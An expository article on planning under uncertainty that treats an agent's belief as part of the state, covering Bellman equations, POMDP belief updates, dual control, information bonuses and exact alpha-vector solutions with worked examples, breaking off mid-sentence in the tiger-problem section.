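# Planning When an Agent's Beliefs Are Part of the State

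## States, beliefs and Bellman's equation

Planning under uncertainty is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm, robot or program, should choose a series of actions when it cannot be sure what they will lead to. In the simplest problems, the agent knows its present situation and only the future is uncertain. Most real problems also involve uncertainty about the present, since a doctor cannot see a disease directly and a driver cannot see what the next driver intends to do. Such an agent has to act on a belief, a probability distribution over whatever it does not know, which it updates as evidence comes in. From the 1950s onwards, mathematicians and engineers worked out that a planner can treat this belief as part of the agent's situation, just like its position or bank balance. The planner can then value an action for the information it provides as well as for its reward.

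### Planning when the state is visible

The mathematics goes back to Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming, a method for problems that need a series of decisions. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) considered a system whose state is described by a few numbers, and a decision maker who acts on it repeatedly. Listing every possible sequence of decisions and comparing their returns is impractical even for modest problems, so Bellman looked for a rule that gives the right decision for the current state, whatever came before. Such a rule exists because of the principle of optimality. Under this principle, whatever the first decision in an optimal plan was, the remaining decisions must be optimal from the state it led to.

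The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four things:

- a set of states, with $s$ for the current state and $s'$ for the next one
- a set of actions, $a$
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability of landing in $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$
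- a reward function $R(s,a)$, the expected immediate reward for taking $a$ in $s$

"Markov" means that the current state and action fix the odds of what follows, so that knowing earlier states adds nothing. The horizon $k$ is the number of decisions left. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and it may depend on $k$, since an agent on its last move has no reason to invest. The value function $V_k(s)$ is the best expected total reward from $s$ with $k$ decisions to go. Set $V_0(s)=0$, and the Bellman equation gives the rest:

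$$V_k(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_{k-1}(s') \Big)$$

Bellman (1957) wrote the same recurrence with different symbols in *A Markovian Decision Process*. Problems with no fixed end usually include a discount factor that shrinks each later reward, which keeps the sum finite. When the end is fixed, the factor can equal one and so can be left out of the recurrence.

Backward induction solves the equation from the last decision to the first. For example, a machine may be either sound or worn. Running it for a day earns 10 if it is sound and 2 if it is worn. A sound machine that runs becomes worn with probability 0.2, and a worn one stays worn until it is repaired. Repair costs 3, earns nothing that day, and leaves the machine sound.

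| State | Run, 1 left | Repair, 1 left | Run, 2 left | Repair, 2 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10 | −3 | 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 18.4 | −3 + 10 = 7 |
| Worn | 2 | −3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | −3 + 10 = 7 |

With one decision left, the owner should run the machine in either state, so $V_1$ is 10 for sound and 2 for worn. The two-step calculation needs only these two values to account for the future. With two decisions left, the owner should repair a worn machine, and $V_2$ is 18.4 for sound and 7 for worn. Backward induction saves little work over two steps, but the saving grows quickly with the number of steps. Over ten steps, even this small problem has more than a million policies ($4^{10}$), while backward induction needs only 40 sums.

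Bellman's 1957 paper also considers a machine, but a more complicated one. Several sources of failure, some of them hidden, can cause breakdowns or defective items. At each stage the manager may run the machine, inspect a source of trouble or replace a part. Bellman defines the state as the number of items produced since the manager last examined each source. These counts are the part of the manager's knowledge that bears on the machine's condition, not the condition itself, and they determine the odds of failure.

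### When the agent cannot see the state

An owner who cannot tell sound from worn cannot use the table above. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) covers this case by adding to the MDP observations, $o$, and a function $O(s',a,o)$ that gives the probability of observing $o$ after taking action $a$ and reaching state $s'$. The agent receives $o$ but never $s'$ itself.

One shortcut is to treat the latest observation as the state. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows that this can fail badly, using an example with two states that look identical. In each state, one action gives a reward of $+R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is. The correct action in one state is the wrong action in the other. An agent that could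 see the state would collect $R$ at every step. An agent that always takes the same action collects $R$ at most once and then loses $R$ at every step. Choosing between the actions at random with equal probability averages zero. Strictly alternating them loses $R$ at most once and earns $R$ at every step from then on, but the agent has to remember its last action, because the right action depends on the history and the observation never changes.

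Outside such toy problems, an agent's view often fits several places. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a picture of a door, which could match many locations in a building, each needing a different action. The survey calls this perceptual aliasing.

The Bellman equation fails here if we write it with $o$ in place of $s$, because it then needs a fixed probability of seeing $o'$ next after taking $a$ on seeing $o$. That probability isn't fixed. It depends on which hidden state the agent is in, and the history gives evidence about that state. The agent could correctly use the entire history as its state, but this is unwieldy because the history gets longer with every step. A belief over the hidden states summarizes the history.

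### Bayes' rule and one belief update

Bayes' rule says how evidence should change a belief. For a hypothesis $x$ and evidence $e$,

$$P(x \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid x)\,P(x)}{P(e)}$$

The prior probability of $x$ goes up if $x$ made the evidence likelier than it was overall, and down if it made it less likely. In a POMDP the agent also has to allow for its own action having moved things. Writing $b(s)$ for the probability that belief $b$ puts on state $s$, the new belief is

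$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor $O$ weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells. Cell 3 holds a star, and the others look alike. The agent can go EAST or WEST. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. A move into a wall leaves it in place. At the start, the agent knows only that it is not at the star.

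| Moment | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (star) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After EAST, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After seeing no star | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After a second EAST, still no star | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

In the second row, the probability of cell 2 is 0.333 × 0.9 = 0.3, because the agent must have started in cell 1 and moved successfully. Seeing no star rules out cell 3, which had a third of the probability, and dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.667 gives the third row.

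The agent sees the same blank cell before each of these moves, yet the probability that going EAST will find the star is 0.33 the first time, 0.45 the second, and would be 0.22 the third. The belief can serve as the state because it determines these probabilities, which the blank view does not. The belief also determines the best move. If the agent has one move left after two fruitless moves EAST, going WEST finds the star with probability 0.68, against 0.22 for EAST. After two fruitless moves WEST, EAST is the better last move, but it finds the star with probability only 0.09, against 0.01 for WEST.

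A belief computed this way is a sufficient statistic, meaning it keeps all the information from the history that the agent needs to choose well from now on. A POMDP can therefore be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs, called the belief MDP.

A belief over a continuous quantity can be just as compact. Baley and Veldkamp (2022), in *Bayesian Learning*, use normal distributions, which need only a mean and a precision (one divided by the variance). When a signal arrives, its precision is added to the old precision, and the new mean is the average of the old mean and the signal, weighted by their precisions. A prior mean of 10 with precision 1, followed by a signal of 16 with precision 2, gives a mean of 14 with precision 3.

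### What an agent may be unsure of

An agent can be uncertain about more than the hidden state. A delivery robot in a hospital may be nearly sure that it is in the north-east corner of a floor without knowing whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh. It may also not know how often its wheels slip, in which case $T$, part of the rules of the environment, is unknown. If a porter is coming the other way, the robot may not know whether the porter tends to step left or right, whether the porter has noticed it, or which way the porter expects it to go.

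| Unknown | What the belief covers | What the agent plans over |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden state | Possible states $s$ | $b$ |
| The rules | Possible values of $T$ and $R$ | $(s,b)$ |
| How peers act | A peer's odds of taking each action in each situation | $(s,b)$ |
| What peers believe | Possible states together with possible beliefs of the peer | $b$, which now contains beliefs |

Any of these can go into the state, though the two middle rows assume that the agent can see $s$; if it cannot, $b$ has to cover $s$ as well. Unknown rules need almost no new theory. The slip rate of the wheels can be treated as hidden state that never changes, and the robot updates its belief about it with the same rule it uses for the floor. An action distribution, the agent's estimate of how likely a peer is to take each action in each situation, can be handled the same way if the peer's habits are fixed.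 If a porter is also learning, the robot needs a nested belief, a belief about someone else's belief, because what the porter does next depends on what the porter believes. If the porter is also wondering about the robot, the nesting has no obvious place to stop.

An agent's uncertainty about how its environment works differs from chance within that environment. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with arcade games. Uncertainty about which shape will come next in Tetris is aleatoric, because it remains even for a player who knows exactly how the game works. An agent built to play any arcade game also starts out with epistemic uncertainty about how the particular game works, which it reduces by playing. The paper's agent keeps a "situational state", which summarizes its current situation, and an "epistemic state", which is whatever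 knowledge of the environment it retains, even if that is only the weights of a neural network. In planning, "epistemic state" is used slightly differently, for the full state of a problem when that state includes what the agent believes about its environment or its peers.

### Belief as a parameter, belief as part of the state

An agent can update its belief correctly without considering future updates when it plans. Suppose an agent has two decisions to make. Each time, it can take a certain payoff of 0.55 or toss a coin that pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely, so it estimates the chance of heads at 0.5.

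An agent could treat this belief as a fixed parameter and plan as if today's estimate were final. Since 0.5 is less than 0.55, it would take the sure payment both times, for a total of 1.10. It would learn nothing about the coin, so its estimate would never change. With a hundred decisions, it would take the sure payment every time and end with 55.

Now let $b$ be the probability that the coin is the good one, and put $b$ where $s$ stood in the Bellman equation. Heads would raise $b$ from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance of heads on the next toss to 0.82. Tails would lower $b$ to 0.1, and the agent would go back to the sure payment. So $V_1(0.9)=0.82$ and $V_1(0.1)=0.55$, and

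$$V_2(0.5) = \max\big(0.55 + 0.55,\;\; 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.82 + 0.5 \times 0.55\big) = 1.185$$

The agent should toss. It gives up 0.05 now and expects to gain 0.135 on the next decision, because it will know more by then. Over a hundred decisions, even the simple plan of tossing once and then always choosing whichever option looks better has an expected return of about 68.

In control engineering, planning as if the current best estimate were true is called certainty equivalence. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that many working controllers do this and tend to overshoot at the start, when the estimate is poor. A controller that uses the whole distribution instead of a single estimate acts more gently the less it knows. This avoids the overshooting, but the controller can become so cautious that it never learns anything. It still treats the belief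 as a fixed parameter, because its calculation leaves out how the belief will change.

Certainty equivalence is sometimes optimal. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) restates a classic theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse, under which certainty equivalence is optimal for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs if and only if the agent's actions cannot change how precisely it knows the state. Derpich and Yüksel found a counterexample to the "only if" half, in which actions affect the precision but certainty equivalence is still optimal. The "if" half is the useful one for a planner, but it does not apply when a sensor works better in some places than in others, because moving then changes how precisely the agent can measure the state. It also does not apply in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian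 Dual Control Problem* (2026), where each input incurs a cost and also determines how much the next measurement will reveal about an unknown parameter. That paper uses dynamic programming over a two-dimensional belief state.

Cogley and Sargent (2008), in *Anticipated Utility and Rational Expectations as Approximations of Bayesian Decision Making*, computed the exact Bayesian rule for several problems in which a consumer smooths spending over time without knowing the transition probabilities. They compared it with the rules of two other consumers, one who takes the shortcut of updating by Bayes' rule but planning as if no further updating will happen, and one who knows the probabilities. The shortcut came closer to the exact rule. These problems probably favour the shortcut, because a saver sees much the same income figures whatever they spend, while the agent with the coin learns about it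 only by tossing it.

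## The 1950s and 1960s: the belief becomes the state

Using a belief as the state, as in the coin example, is nearly as old as dynamic programming. Statisticians already had a problem that called for it, in which an experimenter with two treatments must decide, patient by patient, whether to use the one that looks better or learn more about the other. In 1956, in *A Problem in the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Bellman took a simple version in which one option has known odds of success and the other does not. The experimenter starts with a prior over the unknown odds, and the state is the number of successes and failures so far with the unknown option. Only the experimenter's knowledge changes from one trial to the next.

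Bellman soon generalized the idea. In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes—I*, Bellman and Kalaba set out to give a mathematical foundation for any process in which a controller adapts to its environment as it gains experience. Their examples range from adaptive filters to physics, where theory and experiment guide each other.

Counts make a compact state because after $n$ trials of one option there are $2^n$ possible sequences of results but only $n+1$ possible pairs of counts. This reduction matters in practice. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem* (2019), a survey of the version with two uncertain options, shows that exact Bayesian designs are feasible for much larger problems than researchers commonly believe.

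### A partner who may refuse

The same method works when the unknown probability concerns another agent's choices. Suppose an agent has three chances to offer a partner a deal. The agent gains 1 if the partner accepts, loses 1.2 if the partner refuses, and gets 0 if it makes no offer. The partner accepts each offer with a fixed probability $p$, and the agent initially believes that every $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

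By Bayes' rule, after $a$ acceptances and $r$ refusals the density of $p$ is proportional to $p^a(1-p)^r$. The chance that the partner accepts the next offer is the mean of that distribution,

$$m = \frac{a+1}{a+r+2}$$

and the expected immediate reward of an offer is $m - 1.2(1-m) = 2.2m - 1.2$. An offer therefore pays for itself only if $m$ is above 0.545. At the start $m$ is 0.5.

The table shows every branch. Not offering uses up a decision and leaves the belief unchanged, so its value is the best value from the same counts with one fewer decision left.

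| Decisions left | Replies so far | $m$ | Value of offering | Value of not offering | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1/2 | −0.1 | 0 | Don't offer |
| 1 | 1 acceptance | 2/3 | 0.267 | 0 | Offer |
| 1 | 1 refusal | 1/3 | −0.467 | 0 | Don't offer |
| 1 | 2 acceptances | 3/4 | 0.45 | 0 | Offer |
| 1 | 1 of each | 1/2 | −0.1 | 0 | Don't offer |
| 1 | 2 refusals | 1/4 | −0.65 | 0 | Don't offer |
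| 2 | None | 1/2 | −0.1 + ½ × 0.267 + ½ × 0 = 0.033 | 0 | Offer |
| 2 | 1 acceptance | 2/3 | 0.267 + ⅔ × 0.45 + ⅓ × 0 = 0.567 | 0.267 | Offer |
| 2 | 1 refusal | 1/3 | −0.467 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × 0 = −0.467 | 0 | Don't offer |
| 3 | None | 1/2 | −0.1 + ½ × 0.567 + ½ × 0 = 0.183 | 0.033 | Offer |

With one decision left and no replies yet, the agent should keep quiet. With two or three left, it should make the offer, even though its estimate of the partner is the same. The offer loses 0.1 on average, but the agent learns from an acceptance that further offers are worth making, and after a refusal it can stop and lose nothing more.

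The best plan over three decisions is to keep offering until the first refusal. Half the time the partner refuses at once and the agent loses 1.2. One time in six the agent loses 0.2, one time in twelve it gains 0.8, and one time in four the partner accepts all three offers and it gains 3. The agent therefore loses money two times in three but gains 0.183 on average. An agent that knew $p$ from the start would average 0.682 over the three decisions, since it would make offers only to partners likely enough to accept.

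A planner that treats 0.5 as final values every offer at −0.1, however many decisions are left, and never makes one.

### Dual control

Feldbaum, a control theorist in Moscow, reached the same conclusion from engineering. An automatic controller has to steer a plant whose characteristics it does not fully know, and it may be able to learn them only by acting on the plant and watching what happens. Feldbaum called this situation "dual control" in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). The later parts of the series derive the optimal rule and apply it. *Theory of dual control* (1961) includes a system that searches for the lowest point of a parabola, where the controller cannot tell which way is down without moving. In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), dual control combines trial actions "of a cognitive nature" with actions that bring the plant to the required state. Often a single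 action does both, as the offer to the partner does.

Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, distinguishes feedback control, which uses past measurements but does not account for future ones, from closed-loop control, which accounts for both. A feedback controller still learns, but only by accident. Certainty equivalence and a subtler method, open-loop feedback, are both feedback control. At each step, open-loop feedback finds the fixed sequence of future actions with the lowest expected cost, takes the first action, and repeats the calculation after the next measurement.

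Open-loop feedback keeps the whole probability distribution, but with the partner it still makes the mistake of treating 0.5 as final. Nothing in a fixed sequence can depend on a reply, so a sequence with $n$ offers has an expected value of $-0.1n$, and the best sequence has no offers. Replanning doesn't help, because an agent that makes no offers gets no new evidence.

Tse writes the equation for the best closed-loop controller. Its state is an "information state", which is enough to represent the past, and its cost-to-go is calculated as if the controller will make the best possible use of future observations. The equation is hard to solve because the information state may be infinite-dimensional or grow with time. Tse's algorithm therefore keeps only the mean and covariance of the estimate and approximates the cost-to-go around a nominal path. Two decades later, the optimal controller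 was still easy to characterise but hard to compute, as Wittenmark (1995) noted in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, an overview of the many approximate dual controllers that engineers had built by then.

### From hidden states to a belief MDP

Counts are enough for the partner because $p$ never changes, but a machine's wear or a patient's illness changes while the agent is trying to identify it. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, likens the planner to a frog on a foggy lily pond, unsure which pad it is on. Monahan credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP and Striebel with proving, for a wide class of control problems, that the conditional distribution of the hidden state is a sufficient basis for decisions. At about the same time, Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and Aoki separately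 formulated the finite-horizon problem. These results established the belief MDP.

The update formula follows from two facts. The next state depends on the history only through the present state and action, and the observation depends only on the new state and the action. Let $h$ be the history (the starting belief and every action and observation since) and $b$ the belief it leads to. Then the probability of reaching $s'$ and observing $o$ after action $a$ is

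$$P(s',o \mid h,a) = O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

Summing this over $s'$ gives $P(o \mid a,b)$, the probability of the observation, and dividing by that probability gives the new belief $\tau(b,a,o)$. The sum over $s$ spreads the belief out, because the state may have changed, and the factor $O$ usually sharpens it again. Feldbaum (1962), in *On optimal control of Markov processes*, found both processes in a simple optimal controller, which stores new information about the plant while its old information decays.

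The formula does not include the agent's policy. The history already contains the agent's actions, and the agent chose each one using only the history before it, so its reasons for choosing them give no further evidence about the state. A planner can therefore compute future beliefs before it has settled on a plan.

Now put the belief into the Bellman equation. The immediate reward becomes an average over states, and the next state becomes the next belief, which depends on the observation. With $V_0(b)=0$,

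$$V_k(b) = \max_a\Big(\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \sum_o P(o \mid a,b)\,V_{k-1}\big(\tau(b,a,o)\big)\Big)$$

If the observation always reveals the state, every belief after the first puts all its probability on one state, and this equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation. The partner table is another special case, in which $s$ is $p$, the state never changes, and the observation is the partner's reply.

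We still have to prove that an agent that plans this way loses no expected reward by forgetting its history. Let $W_k(h)$ be the best expected total reward with $k$ decisions left for an agent that can use its entire history $h$. We claim that $W_k(h)=V_k(b)$ for every history $h$ that leads to belief $b$.

With no decisions left, both are zero. Now suppose the claim holds for $k-1$. An agent that remembers everything faces

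$$W_k(h) = \max_a\Big(E[R \mid h,a] + \sum_o P(o \mid h,a)\,W_{k-1}(h,a,o)\Big)$$

where $(h,a,o)$ is the history extended by one step. The expected reward is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$, which depends on $h$ only through $b$. So does the probability of each observation, by the derivation above. The extended history leads to the belief $\tau(b,a,o)$, so by assumption $W_{k-1}(h,a,o)$ equals $V_{k-1}(\tau(b,a,o))$. Substituting all three turns the right-hand side into the belief equation, so $W_k(h)=V_k(b)$, and the same actions attain the maximum in both. By induction the claim holds for every horizon.

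The proof works for the belief and for any other summary of the history that determines the expected reward of each action and the probabilities of the next summary. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a set of lecture notes on POMDPs, calls such a summary an "information state" and shows that planning over any information state gives the same values as planning over full histories. Some information states are much smaller than the belief. For a machine that the owner can inspect, the result of the last inspection and the time since then are enough, which is close to the state Bellman chose in 1957.

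The proof assumes that the agent knows $T$, $O$ and $R$. Monahan treats work on unknown transition rules as a separate literature. The proof also assumes that the noise is independent across steps, because otherwise the history could contain information about the future that the belief leaves out.

Mathematicians are still extending the reduction to other sensors. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (Díaz-Infante Velasco, García Gómez and Minjárez-Sosa, 2026) covers alarms and threshold detectors, which report only the region that contains the hidden state. The update restricts the belief to that region and rescales it, as happened in the corridor when the agent saw no star. The planner's state is then the reported region together with the belief inside it. The paper also bounds the error in the value function that results from using an approximate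 belief.

### When probing is worth nothing

The belief equation has a simple, exact solution for one important family of problems, those with linear dynamics, normal noise and quadratic costs. For example, suppose a control $u$ moves a hidden position $x$ to $x' = x+u+w$, where $w$ is noise with variance $q$. A sensor then measures $x'$ with noise of variance $r$. Each step costs $u^2 + x'^2$, so a good controller holds the position near zero without using much force. The controller's belief about the position is normal, with mean $m$ and variance $\Sigma$.

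After the move but before the reading, the variance is $P = \Sigma + q$. The reading reduces it to $\Sigma'$, where $1/\Sigma' = 1/P + 1/r$. The control $u$ appears in neither formula, so the controller can calculate how uncertain it will be at every later step before it takes the first one.

With one decision left, the expected cost is $u^2 + (m+u)^2 + P$. The best control is $-m/2$, and the lowest cost is $m^2/2 + \Sigma + q$. With two decisions left, the controller adds that lowest cost for the following step, averaged over the readings it might get. The total is

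$$u^2 + 1.5\,(m+u)^2 + 1.5P + 0.5\,\Sigma' + q$$

and the best control is $-0.6m$. A controller that could see the position would use the same two rules with $x$ in place of $m$.

Because of the term $0.5\,\Sigma'$, a better sensor would lower the cost, so information has value here. But no choice of $u$ changes $\Sigma'$, so the controller cannot get more information by acting. Tse makes the same point about the general case, where the cost-to-go includes future uncertainty but the control does not affect it, so the optimal controller does not probe.

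Under the separation principle, engineers can design the two parts of the controller independently. One part estimates the state with the Kalman filter, a standard recursive method, and the other chooses the control from that estimate. Certainty equivalence is a stronger property, in which the control rule is also the one that would be right if the estimate were exact. The linear-Gaussian problem has both properties.

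If the controller does not know how strongly $u$ moves the position, the result fails and probing can become useful again. The result also requires a single controller that remembers its readings. Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample has two controllers that do not share their readings.

### Does information need a reward of its own?

Many designers give agents an explicit bonus for reducing uncertainty. One argument for the bonus is that maximising reward "does not naturally accommodate epistemic objectives", as Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) put it in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. They are describing an ordinary MDP, whose agent sees the state and knows the rules, and so has nothing to learn. The question is whether the argument also holds for the belief equation.

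In the partner example it does not. With three decisions left, the value of the decisions after the first offer averages 0.283. If the agent never heard the reply to that offer, the later decisions would be worth 0.033, so hearing the reply is worth 0.25. With two decisions left it is worth 0.133, and with one left it is worth nothing. The belief equation already includes these amounts in the expected value of the next belief. Free information can never lower the value of an optimal plan, because the agent could ignore it.

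A bonus for learning usually rewards the expected fall in entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. One reply from the partner reduces the agent's entropy about $p$ by 0.193 nats on average (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms), whether one decision remains or a hundred. An agent that looks one step ahead and adds a fixed bonus per nat will make the first offer only if the bonus exceeds 0.52. But then it will also make the offer on its last decision, when it has no use for the answer, so no fixed bonus leads to the right choice both times. A bonus that shrinks towards the end could, but finding the right size for it takes much the same work as solving the equation.

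The case for the bonus is stronger when the purpose of the task is to gain knowledge. A surveillance drone or a diagnostic test may gather information that no later decision will use. In 2010 Araya-López, Buffet, Thomas and Charpillet introduced ρ-POMDPs for such problems. In a ρ-POMDP the reward is a function $\rho(b,a)$ of the belief itself, such as its negative entropy, rather than an average of rewards for states. The sufficiency proof still works because it requires the expected reward to depend only on the belief and the action.

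An ordinary reward can often replace a reward on beliefs. Suppose the agent finishes by reporting a probability distribution $g$ over the states and receives a reward of $\log g(s)$ when the true state is $s$. Its expected reward, $\sum_s b(s)\log g(s)$, is highest when it reports its actual belief $b$, and then equals the negative entropy of $b$. The agent therefore gathers information to improve its report. The same construction works for any convex reward on beliefs, since a convex function is the upper envelope of linear ones and each linear one is an ordinary reward for some report. It does not work for a reward for staying ignorant. So ρ-POMDPs mostly make information-gathering goals easier to write down, which is useful when the set of possible reports would be infinite.

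Active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, goes further and makes information part of every objective. It scores a plan $u$ by its expected free energy, which Nuijten and colleagues define as

$$G(u) = E\left[\log\frac{q(x \mid u)}{\hat p(x)}\right] + E\left[\log\frac{1}{q(y \mid x,\theta)}\right] - E\left[\log\frac{q(\theta \mid y,x)}{q(\theta \mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ stands for the future states, $y$ for the observations, $\theta$ for unknown parameters, $q$ for the agent's predictions and $\hat p$ for the states it prefers. Lower is better. The first term, risk, is the gap between the states the agent expects and the ones it prefers. The second, ambiguity, is high when observations would say little about the state. The third, novelty, is the expected gain in information about the parameters. There is no separate weight for information, because preferences enter as log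 probabilities too. How sharply $\hat p$ favours some states over others sets the exchange rate.

Nuijten and colleagues show that an agent can plan this way by variational inference, the standard method for approximating Bayesian beliefs. When they add three "epistemic priors" to the agent's model, the usual inference objective splits into the expected value of $G$ plus a penalty for changing beliefs. This puts planning and perception into one calculation. It gives less reason to think the information terms belong in that calculation, because they chose the priors to produce those terms.

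One of their test problems, the T-maze, shows what the information terms are for. An agent at a junction must pick the arm that holds a reward, and a cue elsewhere in the maze reveals which arm that is. Suppose the reward is 1 and the detour to the cue subtracts 0.1. An agent planning over beliefs values going straight to an arm at 0.5 and checking the cue first at 0.9, so it checks the cue. But $G$ scores fixed sequences of actions. A fixed sequence that visits the cue and then turns left has an expected reward of only 0.4, because the turn cannot depend on the cue. Without an information term, such a planner would skip the cue, for the same reason that open-loop feedback never makes the partner an offer. The information terms can fix this, but planning over beliefs avoids the problem without them.

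The two approaches can also be combined. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, write expected free energy as a Bellman equation over the visible state and the belief, and solve it on a grid of beliefs. Earlier versions searched a tree of futures that grows exponentially with depth, while the computation in theirs grows linearly. In effect, this makes active inference a planning problem with a belief-dependent cost.

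They tested it in a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners, either of which might be empty. The agent loses energy at every step and can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. The active inference agents mostly stayed near one source. The ambiguity term probably accounts for some of this, because it rewards clear readings even if they are of no use to the agent. Away from both sources, each of the agent's two readings is a coin flip, while on a source one of them is exact, so the term is 0.69 nats lower for every step spent there, whatever the agent already believes.

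Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared these agents with others that maximise the variety of their own future actions and have no information term. The variety-maximising agents explored more, moving back and forth between the two sources when their energy allowed. Results from such a small world are weak evidence about behaviour in general, but they show that an agent can explore without a reward for information, and that such a reward can keep an agent in one place.

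## 1971 to 1998: computing exact plans over beliefs

The belief equation defines an optimal plan but gives no practical way to compute one. Backward induction solved the machine problem because the machine had two visible states, so $V_k$ needed only two entries in a table. If the owner cannot see the machine's condition, the planner has to work with the probability that it is worn, which can be any number from 0 to 1, so no table can have a row for every belief. Rounding doesn't help much, because with ten hidden states and probabilities in whole hundredths there are more than four trillion beliefs.

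The table for the partner who may refuse avoided this problem because it started from one known belief and listed only the replies that could follow. Planners since 2003 have built on that idea. The first exact methods instead tried to find the best action for every belief an agent could hold.

Edward Sondik found a way to do this in his 1971 doctoral thesis at Stanford, and Smallwood and Sondik (1973) published the result in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*. When the horizon is finite, $V_k$ at each belief is the maximum of a finite set of linear functions, so a computer can store $V_k$ exactly as a list of those functions. Monahan credits Sondik as the first to resolve the computational difficulties of POMDPs.

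### Why a finite number of lines is enough

Each linear function is the payoff of one conditional plan, which specifies the first action and the plan to follow after each possible observation. Let $\alpha(s)$ be the expected total reward from following a particular plan when the true state is $s$. An agent with belief $b$ expects $\sum_s b(s)\alpha(s)$ from that plan, a linear function of $b$. With two states, the graph of this function is a straight line whose ends are the plan's payoffs in the two states.

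The proof that $V_k$ always has this form is by induction. $V_0$ is zero everywhere, which is a single flat line. Now suppose that $V_{k-1}(b)$ is the largest value of $\sum_s b(s)\alpha(s)$ over a finite list $\Gamma_{k-1}$ of such functions. In the belief equation, the term for observation $o$ is $P(o\mid a,b)\,V_{k-1}(\tau(b,a,o))$. The updated belief $\tau(b,a,o)$ has $P(o\mid a,b)$ as its denominator, so the two cancel and leave

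$$\max_{\alpha\in\Gamma_{k-1}}\;\sum_s b(s)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)\,\alpha(s')$$

The division in Bayes' rule was the only part of the update that was not linear in $b$, and it has gone. The agent can choose a different member of the list after each observation. If $\alpha_o$ is its choice after $o$, then each combination of a first action and a set of choices gives one new linear function:

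$$\alpha_{\text{new}}(s)=R(s,a)+\sum_o\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)\,\alpha_o(s')$$

$V_k$ is the upper envelope of these new functions. With $|A|$ actions and $|\Omega|$ possible observations, there are $|A|\times|\Gamma_{k-1}|^{|\Omega|}$ of them. This number is finite, so the claim also holds for $k$.

An upper envelope of lines is convex, so it sags in the middle and rises towards the ends. An agent whose belief is near the middle expects less reward because it is unsure of the state and cannot match its action to it.

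### The tiger problem

The standard small example comes from *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, a 1994 conference paper by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens either door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

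Let $p$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of $10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$. The agent starts with $p = 0.5$ and updates it by Bayes' rule after each sound.

| Sounds heard | $p$ | Expected reward from opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −45 |
| One from the left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Two from the left | 0.97 | 6.7 |
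| One from each side | 0.5 | −45 |

With one decision left, the agent has three plans and so three lines. Opening the right-hand door beats listening when $110p-100$ exceeds $-1$, that is, when $p$ is above 0.9. By symmetry, the agent should open the left-hand door when $p$ is below 0.1. In between, it should listen, because listening has the highest expected reward even though the agent can no longer use what it hears.

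With two decisions left, five lines make up the envelope.

| $p$ | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | Listen, then open left whatever the sound | $9-110p$ |
| 0.02 to 0.39 | Listen; open left if the sound is from the right, otherwise listen again | $7.35-24.2p$ |
| 0.39 to 0.61 | Listen twice | $-2$ |
| 0.61 to 0.98 | Listen; open right if the sound is from the left, otherwise listen again | $24.2p-16.85$ |
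| 0.98 to 1 | Listen, then open right whatever the sound | $110p-101$ |

All of these plans begin by listening, even when the agent is certain where the tiger is. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that opening a door resets the belief to 0.5, and an agent at 0.5 with one decision left can do no better than listen, for a reward of −1. It might as well listen first and open the door afterwards, when it knows more. In the two outermost rows, no single sound could change which door the agent opens, so opening first has the same value.

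With three decisions left, an agent that starts at 0.5 should listen twice, open the opposite door if both sounds came from the same side, and listen again if they did not. The two sounds agree 74.5% of the time, so the plan is worth

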